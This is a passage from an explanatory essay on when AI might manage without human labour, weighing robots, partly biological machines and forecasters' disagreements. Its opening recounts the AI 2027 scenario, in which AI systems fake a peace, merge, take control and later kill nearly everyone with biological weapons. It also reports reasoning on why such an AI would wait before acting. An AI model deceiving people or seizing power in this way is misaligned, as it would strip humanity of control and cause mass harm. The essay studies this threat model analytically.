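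2. *2028.* The United States and China set up special zones where AI plans the economy and ordinary regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.
3. *2029.* The two countries' AI systems arrange a false peace and merge into one. People realise they are obsolete, but most are rich and see no reason to resist.
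4. *Mid-2030.* The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

So the AI takes control with almost no robots and keeps control while people build more. It causes human extinction only once it no longer needs people, about two and a half years after taking control.

In the scenario, robot production grows implausibly fast by the standards of the previous section. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, 200 times this year's expected shipments of humanoids. Reaching that rate by the end of 2028 would take about 7.6 doublings in two years, or one every three months. The scenario's robots needn't all be humanoids, and a superintelligence designs them. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. That estimate may be low for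 this scenario, because it mostly leaves out robots that help to build more robots.

Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode from August, that the AI waits mainly because it loses little by waiting and wants to be extremely sure of a self-sufficient base before it acts. He adds that the team did not think much about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. If he is right, the fourth step might never happen, but people would still have lost control at the first.

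The AI Futures Project team has revised its dates for software milestones several times. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. That is about two years after the AI in the AI 2027 scenario surpasses human researchers. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports about such changes contained substantial errors. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts became slightly shorter again in August.

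By November, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, a forecast he gave in a discussion with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He sees only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems will improve themselves explosively in the next three years without much more computing power or data. For 2027, he expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is much less than running a steelworks would require.

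The team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Yet the economy still doubles roughly every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Machines would have to do most physical work by then. So even under a plan designed to slow it down, AI could come close to managing without people at about the time Cotra expects.

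### Microscopic and partly biological machines

In the debate, Cotra says the first self-sufficient AI could plausibly do without millions of walking robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research, which eventually produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might be microscopic or smaller still, and they could use energy more efficiently than motors and gears.

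Living things are the main reason to take this possibility seriously. A bacterium is too small to see, yet it collects its own materials and energy, repairs itself and makes a complete copy, sometimes in under an hour. No factory has achieved this closure. Cotra suggests that AI systems might one day run inside machines like bacteria, built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect the change to be quicker. A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI piggybacking on human industry. In it, they argue that a superintelligence could move on to more advanced technology without especial difficulty, since even humans built a civilisation and "we're not that smart". Once one AI could do this, companies could run huge numbers of copies almost immediately.

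Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this view is at one end of a spectrum, where AI suddenly becomes far cleverer than people and can invent nanotechnology almost at once. She and many others who worry about AI expect equally extreme technology eventually, but only after intermediate stages, which could include conventional robots.

Materials and energy would limit tiny self-copying machines more than copying speed would. If a gram of them doubled every hour, it would take 40 doublings, or less than two days, to become a million tonnes. No supply of materials and energy could keep up for long, so the machines would multiply only as fast as they could find both. To keep even one data centre running for the AI, they would also have to do more than copy themselves. They might make processors and electricity, for example, or repair the equipment that makes them.

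### Drexler against Smalley

People have long disputed whether machines of this kind could build anything an AI wanted. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right places. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in Scientific American in 2001 that they could never work. He argued that an assembler would have to guide every atom near a chemical reaction to control it, and that there is no room for that many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

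Drexler and Smalley argued again in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes already build proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order. Smalley replied that the machinery of cells works in water, so it cannot make many materials, including steel and silicon crystals. Drexler said that his assemblers would work without water, more like a factory than a cell. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together mechanically would produce the intended reactions.

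A review by the US National Academies, *A Matter of Size* (2006), left the dispute unresolved. It found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines could build, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, and it called for experiments. By then, researchers had moved single atoms and made individual chemical bonds with the tips of special microscopes, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

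Smalley's objections do not apply to Cotra's partly biological machines, because cells work. But such machines might have the same limits as cells, which work in water, at moderate temperatures and with a restricted range of materials. They might therefore be able to make fuel or plastics but not processors, in which case an AI would still need chip factories or a completely different kind of computer.

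Cotra sees biology as a possible short cut around robots, but for Lee it may be the reason good robots are so far off. He suspects that matching the human hand might take an entirely different technology. He thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find one, but developing it could take decades.

The answer depends largely on how much intelligence can speed up research. A superintelligence could read every paper on a subject in an afternoon and choose better experiments than people would. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and materials to form, and at first it would need people or robots to do the laboratory work. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far beyond human ability would discover radically new technology, and neither can extrapolate from a trend because no such system has existed.

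That is why this route makes the forecasts less certain. We can count humanoids and test their hands every year, but microscopic machines might show no commercial progress before a sudden success. If *a* is the chance that robots make AI self-sufficient by a given date, and *b* is the chance that some other technology does, then the chance that at least one succeeds is, if the two are independent,

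*1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

If we use made-up chances of 30 per cent for robots and 25 per cent for other technologies, and treat the two as independent, the chance that at least one makes AI self-sufficient is 47.5 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because both routes depend on very capable AI and so tend to succeed or fail together. Still, someone who thought robots unlikely to be ready within ten years could reasonably give self-sufficient AI a much higher chance than robotics alone would justify. Someone who shares Lee's doubts about both routes would add little probability to the early years and a lot to the distant future.

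### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next two to three years, at least for conventional robots:

| Observation | Whose forecast it would change | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid numbers take off, even if the robots are mediocre | Lee's would become shorter | Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, but few of the robots do factory work |
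| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair faster than expected | Lee's would become shorter | Makers publish little about breakdowns |
| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Cotra's would become longer | Scores are rising quickly |
| Machines stop taking over tasks in the AI production chain | Cotra's would become longer | Unclear without the map of the chain that she wants |

Cotra would also like graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots companies make each year. Neither graph would show much about microscopic machines.

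Lee and Cotra differ over how much humanoids matter. Lee calls them "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances rapidly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that specialised machines are doing 95 to 99 per cent of each job and people are still doing the rest. If companies can instead put humanoids into a growing share of jobs without redesigning the work, he thinks that share could reach 100 per cent after a decade or so. Cotra would count the specialised machines as progress too, because they reduce the number of people AI needs. She accepts, though, that the last few jobs may require humanoids or something more exotic.
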